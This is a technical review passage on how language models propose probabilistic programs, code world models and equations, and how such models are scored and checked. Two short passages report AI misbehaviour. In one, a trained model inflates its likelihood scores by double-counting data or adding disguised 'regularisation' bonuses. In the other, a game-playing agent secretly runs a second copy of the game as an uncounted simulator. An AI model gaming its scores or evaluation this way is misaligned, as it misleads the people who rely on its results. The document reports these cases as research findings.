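1 − (1 − pⁿ)ⁿ − npⁿ(1 − pⁿ)ⁿ⁻¹

With ten variables, this problem has a 29% chance of arising when each possible link is absent with probability p = 0.8, and a 91% chance when p = 0.9. Larger systems must be sparser before it becomes likely. For n variables, the threshold is near p = 1 − ln(n)/n. Some real networks are that sparse. In a network of 1,690 poplar genes, about 99.7% of the possible links are absent, which is just above the threshold of about 99.6%.

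Casolo and colleagues also tested SINDy and a neural network on simulated systems. Even when the resulting models reproduced the recording well, the programs made more mistakes about which influences existed as the systems became sparser. A preference for few terms did not prevent these mistakes. The study covers only linear systems without noise or outside control, and each recording starts from a single state. A researcher who can choose the starting states can always identify such a system, which is a strong reason to do experiments instead of only observing.

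### Proving a property for every model that fits

Sometimes the modeller can avoid the ambiguity by measuring one more quantity, or by working only with combinations that the data determine, such as h/C. She can also look for an experiment for which the remaining models predict different results. If none of this is possible, she can keep all the models that fit and ask for a proof that holds for each of them.

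For the epidemic, suppose that the growth rate is 0.1 a day and that doctors are sure people stay infectious for no more than ten days on average. Then γ is at least 0.1, and β, which is γ + 0.1, is at least 0.2. Growth stops if the immune share exceeds 1 − γ/β. This threshold equals 0.1/β, so it is at most 50%. Immunising just over half the population therefore stops growth in every model in the set, even if we don't know which one is right.

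The tank takes slightly more work. Let q be the unknown weight of the reaction term, and for each value of q, refit the other weights to the six rows. At full power, models with q below about 0.03 level off before 80 °C, and those with a larger q overheat. So the original claim fails for part of the set. But with the heater at 0.6 and the liquid at 50 °C, the models give

dT/dt = −0.36 + 3.14q

This is negative for every q up to 0.11. If the woman knows that q is at most 0.1, she has proved that a tank starting at 20 °C never passes 50 °C while the heater stays at or below 0.6. She only has to check the largest value of q, because the rate rises steadily with q. Running a thousand randomly chosen models would not prove the same thing, because an untested model might behave differently. A full proof would also let the other weights vary within their errors, and would need a somewhat lower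 heater limit.

A proof for the whole set is more cautious than the real tank requires, because it has to allow for the worst member of the set. The real tank could safely run at about 0.85. The bound of 0.1 must come from somewhere other than her record, perhaps from a laboratory test of the liquid, because the six rows alone can't exclude a weight of 0.8. At that weight, the formula predicts that the liquid warms by more than 2 °C a minute at 50 °C.

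## Language models that write probabilistic programs, from 2023

A proof that covers every model in a set does not depend on how plausible each one is. Bayesian statisticians instead give each model a probability, based on how plausible it seemed beforehand and how well it predicted the data. To do this automatically, a machine has to generate candidate models and score them.

### Scoring a whole program

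Duvenaud, Lloyd and colleagues built an early system of this kind, the Automatic Statistician, in 2013 and 2014. It modelled a time series as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves. A formula called the *kernel* sets how strongly the curve's values at two times depend on each other, and so whether the curves tend to be smooth, straight or repeating. The system added and multiplied simple kernels, keeping the combinations that worked best. For example, a repeating kernel multiplied by a straight-line one suits airline passenger numbers, whose seasonal swings grow over the years. Li, Fox and Goodman (2024), in *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*, object that experts had to design this small language of kernels by hand, and that the experts chose models that combine conveniently over models that suit the problem.

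In *Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling*, Saad, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2019) used a grammar that assigns a probability to every program it can generate. Their search makes random changes to a program, and they proved that under certain conditions the distribution of the programs it visits converges to the correct one given the data, which gave this kind of search a firmer basis. A user can then estimate the probability that the data contain some feature, such as a cycle, from the proportion of these programs that include it.

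The correct distribution gives a program m, after seeing data x, a probability proportional to p(m) × p(x | m). The first factor is the program's probability before the data. The second is its *marginal likelihood*:

p(x | m) = ∫ p(x | θ, m) p(θ | m) dθ

Here θ stands for the program's unknown parameters, and p(θ | m), the *prior*, is the program's probability distribution over them before any data. The marginal likelihood averages the probability of the data over the prior, whereas an ordinary fit uses only the best-fitting parameters.

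This average penalises needless flexibility. Suppose one program fixes a coin's chance of heads at 50%, and another allows any chance from 0 to 1 with equal probability. In 20 flips, exactly 10 heads has a probability of 17.6% under the fixed program and 4.8% under the flexible one, which spreads its probability evenly over all 21 possible counts. Observing 10 heads therefore favours the fixed program by nearly four to one, while observing 17 would favour the flexible one by 44 to one.

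### From a description to a program

A language model removes the need for a hand-built grammar because it can write in a general programming language. In *From Word Models to World Models*, Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) had a language model translate an English description into a probabilistic program. A separate inference engine then answered questions by conditioning that program on the facts in the description.

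For the tank, a user might describe a heated liquid in a room at about 20 °C and a slightly unreliable thermometer, and ask how hot the liquid would be after an hour at full power. A reasonable program would be:

```
cooling = sample(LogNormal(log(0.1), 0.5))   # per minute
heating = sample(Normal(4, 1))               # °C per minute at full power
room    = sample(Normal(20, 1))              # °C
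error   = sample(HalfNormal(0.2))            # thermometer error, °C
T       = sample(Normal(20, 1))              # starting temperature
for i in range(number_of_readings):          # one every six seconds
    observe(reading[i], Normal(T, error))
    T = T + 0.1 * (-cooling * (T - room) + heating * u[i])
for step in range(600):                      # the next hour
    T = T + 0.1 * (-cooling * (T - room) + heating)
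return T
```

The first five lines are the priors. The `observe` line describes the sensor noise and compares the model with the record, and the line below it contains the dynamics. An engineer reading the program might not notice that it includes no reaction. Adding one would require a prior for its strength and another term in the dynamics.

### Propose, fit, criticise, revise

Statisticians rarely get a model right the first time. Li, Fox and Goodman automated the usual cycle, called Box's loop after the statistician George Box:

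1. A language model, here GPT-4 with vision, looks at the data and a description of them, and proposes several programs.
2. Standard software fits each program and scores how well it predicts data points left out of the fit.
3. A language model reads the best programs, their scores and their predictions, and writes a critique.
4. The critique and the best programs go into the prompt for the next round.

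They first restricted the system to the Automatic Statistician's kernels and tested it on six time series. Its error was lower than the Automatic Statistician's on three, higher on two and the same on one.

They then let the language model write any program for four datasets that a human expert had already modeled. Higher scores in this table are better.

| Data | Expert's program | Language model's program |
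|---|---|---|
| Coaching for a school exam at eight schools | −30.7 | −30.4 |
| Ages and lengths of 27 dugongs | 22.5 | 23.4 |
| Deaths after infant heart surgery at 12 hospitals | −40.3 | −38.0 |
| Peregrine falcons in the French Jura, 1964 to 2003 | −142.2 | −173.1 |

Only the falcon result differs by more than the uncertainty in the scores. The language model identified the data as a growing population and used the textbook equation for one, logistic growth. But the falcon population first declined, which that equation can't reproduce. When the researchers removed every label that revealed the subject, the system fitted a polynomial and did about as well as the expert. Background knowledge is the main reason to use a language model for this task, but here it led to a worse model.

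In the last experiment, they simulated predators and prey using the standard equations with one small change, which was to raise the number of predators, c, to the power 0.95 in the term for predator growth. The system's programs predicted the later populations much better than the standard equations did. However, one typical program did so by adding three mechanisms that weren't in the simulation: a limit on the prey population, a limit on how fast predators eat, and crowding among the predators. An ecologist might find all three plausible. Good predictions did not show that the mechanisms were right, as with equifinality in rivers.

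### Averaging over many programs

Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, doesn't look for a single best program. His method samples many programs from a language model, fits each one, and averages their answers:

p(z | x) ≈ Σ wₙ p(z | x, mₙ), with wₙ proportional to p(x | mₙ)

Here z is the quantity the user wants to know. The weights don't include the program's prior probability, because programs to which the language model assigns higher probability already appear more often in the sample.

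Suppose a coin lands heads 14 times in 20, and the language model has written three programs that differ only in their prior for the chance of heads. The normal and uniform priors come from Domke's experiment.

| Prior for the chance of heads | Marginal likelihood | Weight | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 0.037 | 26% | 0.50 |
| Normal, mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.057 | 40% | 0.59 |
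| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.048 | 34% | 0.68 |

The averaged estimate is 0.60. The three weights are similar because 20 flips contain little information, so the estimate would change a lot if the language model had written ten copies of one program.

Domke invented new problems so that the language model could not have memorised the answers, and generated 1,024 programs for most of them. Between 83% and 97% of the programs about coins ran, but only about 1% of those for a harder problem, about the density of gold along a rod, did. On the gold problem, with 150 measurements, the weighted average was clearly better than an unweighted one. Weighting made no obvious difference on the problems about a politician's popularity and city temperatures.

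Another problem was to estimate the chance of rain on the day after a 22-day record that ended with three wet days. Programs that treated the days as independent gave about a 36% chance. Others took into account that rain had followed five of the seven earlier wet days, and gave 67%. The marginal likelihood favours the second kind by about 16 to one, which seems right because the wet days come in runs. But nearly all the weight went to a single, more complicated program, which raised the final answer to 79%.

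Some of these weights look wrong. For the coin, Domke reports a weight of about 0.1 for each uniform program and 0.03 for each normal one, although the normal prior has the higher marginal likelihood. Leaving out the constant that makes a normal distribution's total probability equal one (about 4 for this prior) gives his ratio. Stan, the language he used, drops such constants from ordinary statements by default because they make no difference when fitting a single model, but they matter a great deal when comparing models. Domke describes a related problem with truncated distributions in Stan, but not this one.

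Dropping the constants may have affected the results substantially. The most common programs for one version of the coin problem used a beta(60, 60) prior, which is concentrated near 0.5. Their marginal likelihood should be about 0.043, close to the uniform program's 0.048, but Domke reports that they got very low weight. The winning rain program has 21 noise terms, and dropping the constants would have multiplied its score by about 31 for each term, so the 79% may also be an artefact.

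### Scores that depend on how a program is written

Even with the right constants, nobody can calculate the exact marginal likelihood of most programs, so Domke's method uses a lower bound, which is tighter for some programs than for others. Xu (2026), in *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant*, shows that two parameterisations of the same model can get different weights.

Domke's main example is the exam coaching data. One version of the model draws each school's effect from a normal distribution with mean μ and spread τ. The other draws a standard normal number e for each school and sets the effect to μ + τe. The two versions are mathematically identical, but under his procedure the second gets 1.9 times as much weight. With 64 groups instead of eight, it gets 8.9 times as much. For some other models, a simpler form of the bound favours the first style, so always using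 one style would not solve the problem.

Language models can strongly favor one style. Xu asked six models for a total of 360 programs. GPT-4o-mini used the first style in all 47 programs that he could classify, and Claude Opus 5 used it in none of 57. GPT-5.5 used each style about half the time, so repeated runs on the same data could give different answers. To address this, Xu rewrites each program in the other style, checks that the two versions agree, and uses the tighter bound. This nearly closes the gap for the coaching data, but it works only for kinds of rewriting that someone has prepared in advance.

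Mistakes in the score become more serious if a language model learns from it. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write programs with high marginal likelihoods for three coin flips. Some programs reported values above 1,000, although no outcome can have a probability above 1. They inflated their scores by, for example, counting the same data twice or adding a bonus, sometimes under a harmless-sounding name such as "regularisation". The first such programs appeared within five training steps.

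The researchers proved that a restricted language prevents this. The language requires each data point to count exactly once and bans arbitrary additions to the score. They estimate that 62% of 1,163 publicly available Stan models would fit these restrictions with little or no change. The restrictions guarantee that the score is a real probability, but the program can still describe the wrong mechanism.

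*Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) applies model averaging to simulators, using neural networks to estimate each program's probability and parameters. The method first runs every program on random parameters and discards those that crash or return infinite values, a filter the tank program would pass.

### Checking a probabilistic program

A probabilistic program can generate artificial data, which allows several checks that an ordinary formula doesn't.

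The simplest check is to run the program before fitting it to any data and see whether the results are absurd. If the cooling rate had a normal prior with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1, about one simulated tank in six would have a negative cooling rate and heat up when it should cool. This check catches careless priors, but it can't show whether a plausible program describes the real tank. Two different programs can also produce very similar simulations. Xu compared such simulations to distinguish a model with normal errors from one with slightly more frequent large errors, and his test almost never succeeded.

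A *posterior predictive check* fits the program first, then simulates many new datasets from the fitted version. The user chooses a statistic T, such as the largest reading, and calculates

p = (number of simulated datasets with T at least as large as in the real data) / (number simulated)

If p is very small, the program rarely produces data like the real data. The check is rather lenient because the program has already been fitted to the same data. It also detects only problems that affect the chosen statistic.

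It can miss a problem even with an ideal statistic. For the tank, a good statistic compares the errors at 28.5 °C with those at 20 and 37 °C, because the missing reaction pushes the two sets of errors in opposite directions. In the six rows of data, the reaction changes this statistic by about 0.016 °C per minute, while thermometer noise changes it by about 0.12 °C per minute. A typical p-value would be about 0.45, which is no evidence of a reaction.

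*Simulation-based calibration* checks the inference engine. The user draws parameters from the prior, simulates data with them, and runs the engine to recover them from the data. Over many repetitions, 90% intervals should contain the true value 90% of the time. If they don't, the engine is inaccurate. But because the simulated data come from the program being tested, a program with no reaction can still pass.

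Choosing good statistics takes expertise, so *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to choose them. The model reads the program and a description of the data, then writes each statistic as a short Python function that a person can inspect. With 24 independent statistics and a threshold of 0.05, a correct program would fail at least one check 71% of the time. CriticAL therefore applies the standard Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of statistics. In tests on simulated data, its false alarm rate stayed close to the chosen threshold, and it found more real faults than checks of the mean and variance alone.

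The researchers also simulated radon measurements in houses. The radon level depended on the floor where it was measured and on the uranium in the ground, but the starting program left out the floor. CriticAL wrote twenty critiques, of which five were statistically significant, and four of those correctly pointed to the floor. A language model without the statistical test gave generic advice, and programs revised on that advice often included two irrelevant variables as well.

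On real datasets, CriticAL's critiques led to clearly better programs about 80% of the time. But the language model that writes the statistics isn't given the data or the program's predictions. In one case, it failed to give useful advice when a program predicted negative values for quantities that can't be negative. The correction also makes missed faults more likely, because a stricter threshold rejects some real discrepancies.

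### When every program leaves out the same thing

Model averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is roughly right. Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), including Domke, argue in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* that there is no reason to expect this when a language model writes the programs. They generated 250 programs for each of three problems about the cost of natural disasters in American counties. For each problem, Domke's method gave one program at least 99.8% of the weight, even though that program was probably wrong too.

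They tried *stacking*, which chooses the weights that best predict data points left out of the fit. This spread the weight over two or three programs, but the predictions for new counties were almost exactly as good as before. The new weights look less overconfident, but the combined programs still can't represent a mechanism that none of them contains.

If a language model writes 100 programs for the tank and all of them leave out the reaction, they all make the same mistake. Given the six rows and broad priors, each program predicts that the tank levels off at about 63 °C at full power and has less than a one in a thousand chance of passing 80 °C. Averaging their predictions does not correct the mistake, and their agreement is as misleading as that of the SINDy models fitted to different parts of the data.

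Now suppose one of the 100 programs does include a reaction, with a uniform prior from 0 to 1 for its strength. Its marginal likelihood is about half that of each of the others, because the reaction barely improves the fit and the extra parameter carries a penalty. The program therefore gets about 0.5% of the weight, and averaging over all the programs gives about a 0.6% chance of overheating. More readings from the same range hardly help at first. After 1,400 rows, the evidence for the reaction is stronger, but so is the penalty for the wide prior, and the program would typically still score about half as much as each of the others.

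In a case like this, the weights mostly reflect how often the language model included a reaction in its programs. Domke recognises that his method needs a language model that writes a broad range of programs, and suggests trying different prompts. A user could ask directly for ways the liquid might heat itself. For a safety proof, any plausible program that the data haven't ruled out belongs in the set, however small its weight.

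## Language models that write simulators, from 2023

The tank program in the last section draws its cooling rate and thermometer errors at random because the person who wrote it is unsure of them. Some domains have rules that leave no such uncertainty. In a board game, a given move in a given position always has the same result, which a program can compute exactly. A *code world model* is a simulator written as ordinary program code, here by a language model. Before language models wrote whole simulators, they wrote descriptions in a much more limited language that planning software has used since the 1990s.

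### Preconditions and effects

That language, PDDL, describes an action by its *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before the action is possible, and its *effects*, the facts that the action makes true or false. Here is a description of a robot opening a cupboard:

```
(:action open-cupboard
  :parameters (?c - cupboard)
  :precondition (and (standing-at ?c) (hand-free) (shut ?c))
  :effect (and (open ?c) (not (shut ?c))))
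```

To open the cupboard, the robot must be standing at it with a free hand, and the cupboard must be shut. Afterwards the cupboard is open. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Any plan it finds is certain to work in the model.

In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to write such descriptions for 41 actions in three domains: a one-armed household robot, logistics, and changing a tyre. The prompt described each action briefly in English, and GPT-4 created the vocabulary of facts as it went. It then went through all the actions again with the full vocabulary, because a fact created for one action often matters to another. For example, GPT-4 might leave out the fact that a cupboard can be shut until it describes the action of opening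 one.

Graduate students who knew PDDL corrected the results and counted 59 errors, 53 of them in the household domain. Three were syntax errors, and the other 56 were factual errors, such as missing preconditions and effects. For example, GPT-4's description of picking up an object omitted the condition that nothing be stacked on top of it, although the existing predicates could express that condition. A planner using that description could produce a plan in which the robot pulls a plate out from under a pile of cups, and the plan would be provably correct in the model.

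GPT-4 translated the PDDL into English, a person pointed out what was wrong, and GPT-4 changed the code, so people didn't have to edit the PDDL themselves. Fixing the 56 factual errors took 59 messages, because one correction had to be repeated and GPT-4 twice introduced a new error. With the corrected models, an ordinary planner solved 95% of the household tasks and all the logistics tasks, compared with 15% and none when GPT-4 planned on its own.

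These plans are valid according to the corrected models, so the results depend on whether the students found every error that matters. No robot carried out the plans. The planner also sometimes produced odd actions that the model did not rule out, such as resting a knife on a toaster.

Preconditions remain difficult. *Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested a more elaborate system on 103 planning domains, using the small model GPT-4.1-mini. About 93% of the system's descriptions passed a syntax checker, but its preconditions scored only 64% against the reference versions, on a measure that penalises both missing and extra preconditions.

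### WorldCoder

PDDL works well for facts that are true or false, but it is awkward for geometry or motion. WorldCoder, which Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis presented in 2024, has a language model write Python instead. One function returns the next state, and another returns the *reward*, a number that measures success at the task.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, contrasts WorldCoder with the more common approach of asking a language model to predict the result of each action. In WorldCoder, the language model builds a simulator once, and the simulator then runs without it. This saves time because a planner may have to try thousands of sequences of actions. Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues had the same idea independently. In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024), they found that running such code was ten thousand to a million times faster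 than querying a language model.

WorldCoder works in a loop:

1. The agent acts in its environment and records each *transition*, which consists of the state, the action, the reward and the next state.
2. The language model writes a program that should reproduce these transitions.
3. A *replay test* runs the program on every recorded state and action, and compares its predictions with what happened.
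4. If any prediction is wrong, the language model repairs the program.
5. A planner searches the program for actions that lead to reward. The agent tries them, and the new transitions go into the record.

The first version kept several candidate programs and chose which one to repair by *Thompson sampling*, a method for choosing among options with unknown odds of success. It gives each program a probability distribution over how promising it is, draws one random value from each distribution, and picks the program with the highest draw. This favors promising programs but can still select one that has had little testing.

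If an agent has never received a reward, a program that always predicts zero reward would pass the replay test but give the planner nothing to aim for. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026), an extension of WorldCoder, has the agent guess the goal and write the guess into the reward function. The planner then looks for a plan that the model predicts will earn a reward. If the agent guesses that touching a door wins the game, it touches the door and either wins or observes a new transition that refutes the model.

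This optimism makes sense for exploring a game, but an engineer proving safety would want roughly the opposite and would look hardest at the models in which harm is reachable.

### What passing a replay test proves

Suppose that a player stands on a row of numbered squares and has to reach square 5. The agent has recorded three moves, and the language model has written three candidate programs:

```
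record = [(0, "right", 1), (1, "right", 2), (2, "left", 1)]

def plain(x, a):
    return x + 1 if a == "right" else x - 1

def trapdoor(x, a):
    return 0 if (x, a) == (4, "right") else plain(x, a)

def memorised(x, a):
    seen = {(0, "right"): 1, (1, "right"): 2, (2, "left"): 1}
    return seen.get((x, a), x)

def passes_replay(model):
    return all(model(x, a) == after for x, a, after in record)
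```

All three pass, but they disagree about moves that the agent hasn't tried:

| Program | Right from 2 | Right from 4 | Left from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `plain` | 3 | 5 | −1 |
| `trapdoor` | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| `memorised` | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Passing the test proves only that a program agrees with the three recorded moves. The player is now on square 1. A planner using `plain` can prove that four moves to the right reach the goal, but if the real game has the trapdoor, the fourth move sends the player back to the start.

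A held-out test would help a little. If the agent had also recorded a move from square 2 to square 3 and held it out, `memorised` would fail on that move. But only a move from square 4 can distinguish `plain` from `trapdoor`. A preference for short programs also rules out `memorised`, which grows with every new move, but it favours `plain` over `trapdoor` even when there is a trapdoor, just as it favoured a tank without a reaction.

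This game is small enough for the agent to try all twelve combinations of square and move. If the game has no randomness or hidden state, passing the test would then prove the model correct. Larger games don't allow this. In one that Courtis and colleagues describe, the player can click on any of 4,096 points, but their agents had at most 2,000 actions for the whole game.

### A tree search over programs

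Longer simulators rarely work first time, and repeatedly repairing one bad draft can waste a lot of effort. Dainese and colleagues therefore search a tree whose nodes are programs. They score each program on a record of N transitions. For each transition, the program gets a third of a point for the correct next state, a third for the correct reward, and a third for correctly predicting whether the episode ends:

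A = (1/N) Σ ⅓ (state correct + reward correct + ending correct)

The language model can extend the tree in three ways. It can *generate*, keeping the first lines of a program and writing a new version of the rest. It can *improve* a program, using one of the program's wrong predictions and the right answer. It can *fix* a program that crashes, using the error message, with up to three attempts.

To decide which branch to extend, the search uses a variant of a standard rule from game-playing programs. The rule picks the branch with the highest value of

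average score + c √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of times the search has tried this branch, N is now the total for all the branches, and c is a constant. Take c = 0.1, and suppose that one branch has averaged 70% over ten tries and another scored 60% on its only try. The rule gives the first 0.749 and the second 0.755, so the search goes back to the neglected branch.

Dainese and colleagues built a benchmark of 18 simulated control tasks, from simple classical problems to robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. For each task, the language model gets a description and a record of play, usually ten episodes, half of them played at random. The researchers assume that the description is detailed enough to work out the rules. They adapted both the descriptions and the simulators from Gymnasium, a widely used public library, so the original code may well have been in a language model's training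 data. Someone modelling an unfamiliar system would have neither such a detailed description nor a language model trained on existing code for it.

Hu and colleagues later ran both methods on this benchmark with GPT-4.1-mini, alongside their own system. The *return* measures how well a planner does with the world model, scaled so that random actions score 0 and planning with the true simulator scores 1. Actions are either choices from a list or continuous quantities, such as how hard to push.

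| System | Accuracy, listed actions | Accuracy, continuous actions | Return, listed actions | Return, continuous actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCoder | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Tree search | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Agent2World | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.31 |

The results for continuous actions are poor, and may be worse than they look. If Hu and colleagues used the same accuracy formula, a program that predicted only the endings correctly would still score 0.33. The tank's actions are continuous, because its heater can take any setting from 0 to 1.

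With listed actions, the three systems are almost equally accurate, but their returns differ widely. A planner may depend heavily on a few transitions, such as the one that wins the game, and accuracy averaged over all transitions gives these little weight.

### Testers, small programs and exploration

Hu and colleagues blame some of the remaining errors on fixed tests, which can miss faults that only appear when somebody uses the simulator. Agent2World divides the work among several agents. One searches the web for facts missing from the description, and another writes the code. A third writes unit tests, and a fourth looks for faults, such as unreachable goals, by playing in the simulated world. The testing agents choose new tests based on the errors they find.

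Outside knowledge from the web researcher made a large difference. Without that agent, the return on tasks with listed actions fell by 0.39. Manual sorting of the errors showed that early drafts mostly had superficial faults, such as functions with the wrong number of inputs. Testing removed these, and most of the remaining errors were wrong dynamics. All the agents use the same language model, so a tester may make the same mistake as the programmer about how the world works.

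Lehrach and colleagues applied code world models to general game playing in 2025. According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), their language model writes a complete simulator of a game's rules, and a planner searches it directly. In a card game, the planner also needs a set of cards the opponent might hold before it can simulate the next move.

PoE-World, which Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues presented in 2025, replaces the single large program with many small ones, each covering one rule. Every small program gives probabilities for what happens next, and the system multiplies them, with learned weights that set how much each one counts. Suppose one program gives a 90% chance that the player moves right and a 10% chance that she stays put, while another, which covers walls, gives 1% and 99%. With both weights set to one, the products are 0.009 and 0.099,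 so the combined model gives a 92% chance that she stays put.

In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) returned to using a single program for Atari video games. They gave the language model the most informative transitions, such as collisions and objects appearing, along with a file describing the game's objects and layout. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a maze game, the resulting program predicted the player's exact position eight frames later 48.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for PoE-World.

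That comparison is less one-sided than it looks. Dong and colleagues ran PoE-World inside their own planning set-up, because its original planner didn't finish in the time allowed, and they scored only the player's position. On another game, *Alien*, PoE-World predicted better in a test with random actions. At 48.7%, the program still got the player's position wrong more often than right.

OPINE-World concentrates on what the agent hasn't understood yet. For each type of object, action and context, it counts how often each effect followed, and estimates the probability of effect e as

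q(e) = (1 + count of e) / (m + n)

where m is the number of possible effects and n is the number of observations. Suppose there are two possible effects, and clicking a blue square has turned it red four times out of four. The estimate for "turns red" is then 5/6. If the square turned red twice and did nothing twice, the estimate is 1/2. The games have no randomness, so something the model ignores, such as the colour of a neighbouring square, must separate the two cases. The system looks for that distinction and directs the agent to the interactions it understands least.

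Courtis and colleagues tested OPINE-World on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. It scored 78.4 out of 100 with these counts and 58.2 without them. Most of the largest losses came in games where the agent never discovered a mechanism it needed.

Meta's CWM, short for Code World Model, is instead a language model trained on records of running Python programs to predict what code does (*Code World Model*, 2026).

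### Do agents need to write the model as code?

None of these results shows that writing a simulator is what makes an agent succeed, because the systems differ in many other ways. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested this directly on the same 25 games. He compared four versions of one agent:

- The *textual* version had to keep a written description of how the game works.
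- The *executable* version also had to keep a simulator and planning code, organised however it liked.
- The *simplification* version also received regular prompts to replace special cases with general rules.
- The *verification* version also had to write its simulator to a fixed template and run a replay test after every change.

The replay test required the simulator to reproduce every cell of the game's 64 × 64 screen exactly after every recorded action. If the agent couldn't explain a visual detail, it could insert an override to pass the test, but the test reported each override as a warning. This keeps an unfinished model usable without hiding what is missing.

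All four versions could run Python at any time, so the textual version could still write short scripts to work something out. It just was not required to maintain a simulator.

Each version played every game once at each of four settings, which combined two OpenAI models with two levels of reasoning effort. The score compares the number of actions the agent needed with the number people needed on their first attempt, and unfinished levels lower the score. The last column gives the verification version's token use as a multiple of the textual version's.

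| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 | 1.8 |
| gpt-5.4, xhigh | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 | 2.1 |
| gpt-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 | 3.2 |
| gpt-5.5, xhigh | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 | 3.3 |

Model and effort affected the score more than the version did. Averaged over the four versions, the score rose from 34 in the first row to 73 in the last. Having to maintain a simulator lowered the score in three of the four settings, probably because it took effort away from playing. Prompts to simplify usually helped, but not in the weakest setting, perhaps because repeated rewriting damaged world models that were still incomplete.

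The verification version came first in every row. Each game was run only once, so the smaller leads are weak evidence by themselves. In the last row, that version scored 4.76 on a game where the textual version scored 90.56. This difference lowered its average by about 3.4 points, more than its lead over the textual version. But if all four versions were equally good, the chance that this one would win all four rows is 1 in 256, so the advantage is probably real. Rodionov does not credit the replay test alone, because the same version also got the fixed template and a set of helper programs.

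He then tried a newer model, gpt-5.6-sol, with a slightly updated agent. At xhigh effort, the verification version completed all 183 levels and scored 98.97, while the textual version missed five levels and scored 92.34. At maximum effort, both completed every level, scoring 98.77 and 95.97 respectively. The verification version needed 7,758 actions, the textual version 10,111 and people 17,135. So the strongest agent could finish these games efficiently without having to keep, simplify or test a simulator.

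The games were already public when OpenAI released gpt-5.5 and gpt-5.6-sol, so either model's training data may have included them. Rodionov hid the names of the benchmark and the games, but a model could still recognise a game from its observations. The public games are an easier demonstration set, and he did not test the agents on the private ones. Early in development, before he tightened the set-up, one agent seems to have started a second copy of the real game and used it as a simulator that didn't count towards its score.

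The experiment measures how well agents play, which isn't quite what matters for safety. An engineer who wants a proof needs an executable model even if the agent plays just as well without it, because no verifier can compute with a description in English. But the result weakens the hope that developers will build such models anyway to make agents more capable. At maximum effort, the verification version used 3.4 times as many tokens and scored 2.8 points higher.

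### From games to tanks and people

The 2026 systems described here were all built for games and tested on them. OPINE-World can handle hidden state only if the agent can reconstruct it from what it has already seen. Courtis and colleagues say that random or continuous environments would require significant extensions. Rodionov did not test longer, noisier or real-world environments, and says his results can't show how the agents would do there.

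In their survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort world models for language-model agents by their form and by the kind of world they describe. They list no executable models of social worlds and four of physical worlds, but one of the four is Agent2World, whose physical worlds are text games and simulated robots. In another survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) say that methods for checking that a machine-built environment works correctly are well established, but that few researchers have studied how to test its fidelity.

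Failure also does less harm in games than in most other settings. Rodionov's agent loses often, and after each loss it gets a prompt to explain what went wrong and update its model. The woman with the tank can't learn about overheating through repeated failure. People are even harder to model, because they may change their behaviour once they know what a model predicts about them.

The replay test is much weaker outside a game. On a 64 × 64 screen, a single wrong cell proves that the model has missed something. For the tank, the test must allow for the thermometer's typical error, which is about ten times the error that leaving out the reaction causes in a one-minute prediction. A simulator without the reaction would therefore pass, and she would need other checks, such as whether its heat flows add up, or a new experiment to find out that something is missing.

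## Language models that search for equations, from 2024

A genetic search such as PySR has no information about what its columns of numbers mean, so it tries many formulas that no physicist would write. A language model's training data include physics textbooks. Since 2024, researchers have used language models to propose formulas and then used data to choose among them.

### Skeletons and constants

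Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-SR*, have a language model write each candidate as a Python function with blanks for the constants. For the tank, it might write this *skeleton*:

```
def rate(T, u, params):
    cooling = -params[0] * (T - params[1])
    heating = params[2] * u
    return cooling + heating
```

The search repeats four steps:

1. A prompt describes the problem and its variables, and shows two earlier candidates. The language model writes four new skeletons.
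2. A standard optimiser fits the constants in each skeleton to the data.
3. The program scores each skeleton by its mean squared error.
4. Skeletons that improve on earlier ones go into a store, from which later prompts take their examples. The choice favours low errors and short programs.

Leaving the constants to an optimiser greatly reduces the error. The researchers measured squared error as a share of the data's variance, so always predicting the average would score about 1. On one problem, the error was 0.0000002 with the optimiser and 0.38 when GPT-3.5 had to write the constants itself.

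The optimiser can also fit constants inside an exponential. If the language model proposed an exponential for the tank's reaction term, the optimiser could adjust how fast the heat doubles, which SINDy could not do.

Shojaee and colleagues tested the method on two oscillators with invented forces, a model of bacterial growth with invented effects of temperature and acidity, and real measurements of stretched aluminium. The table gives the errors on data outside the range used for fitting. The program uDSR combines a neural network with genetic programming.

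| Problem | PySR | uDSR | LLM-SR with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator 1 | 0.31 | 0.0007 | 0.0005 |
| Oscillator 2 | 0.0098 | 0.0015 | 0.00004 |
| Bacterial growth | 1.01 | 5.46 | 0.026 |
| Stretched aluminium | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.052 |

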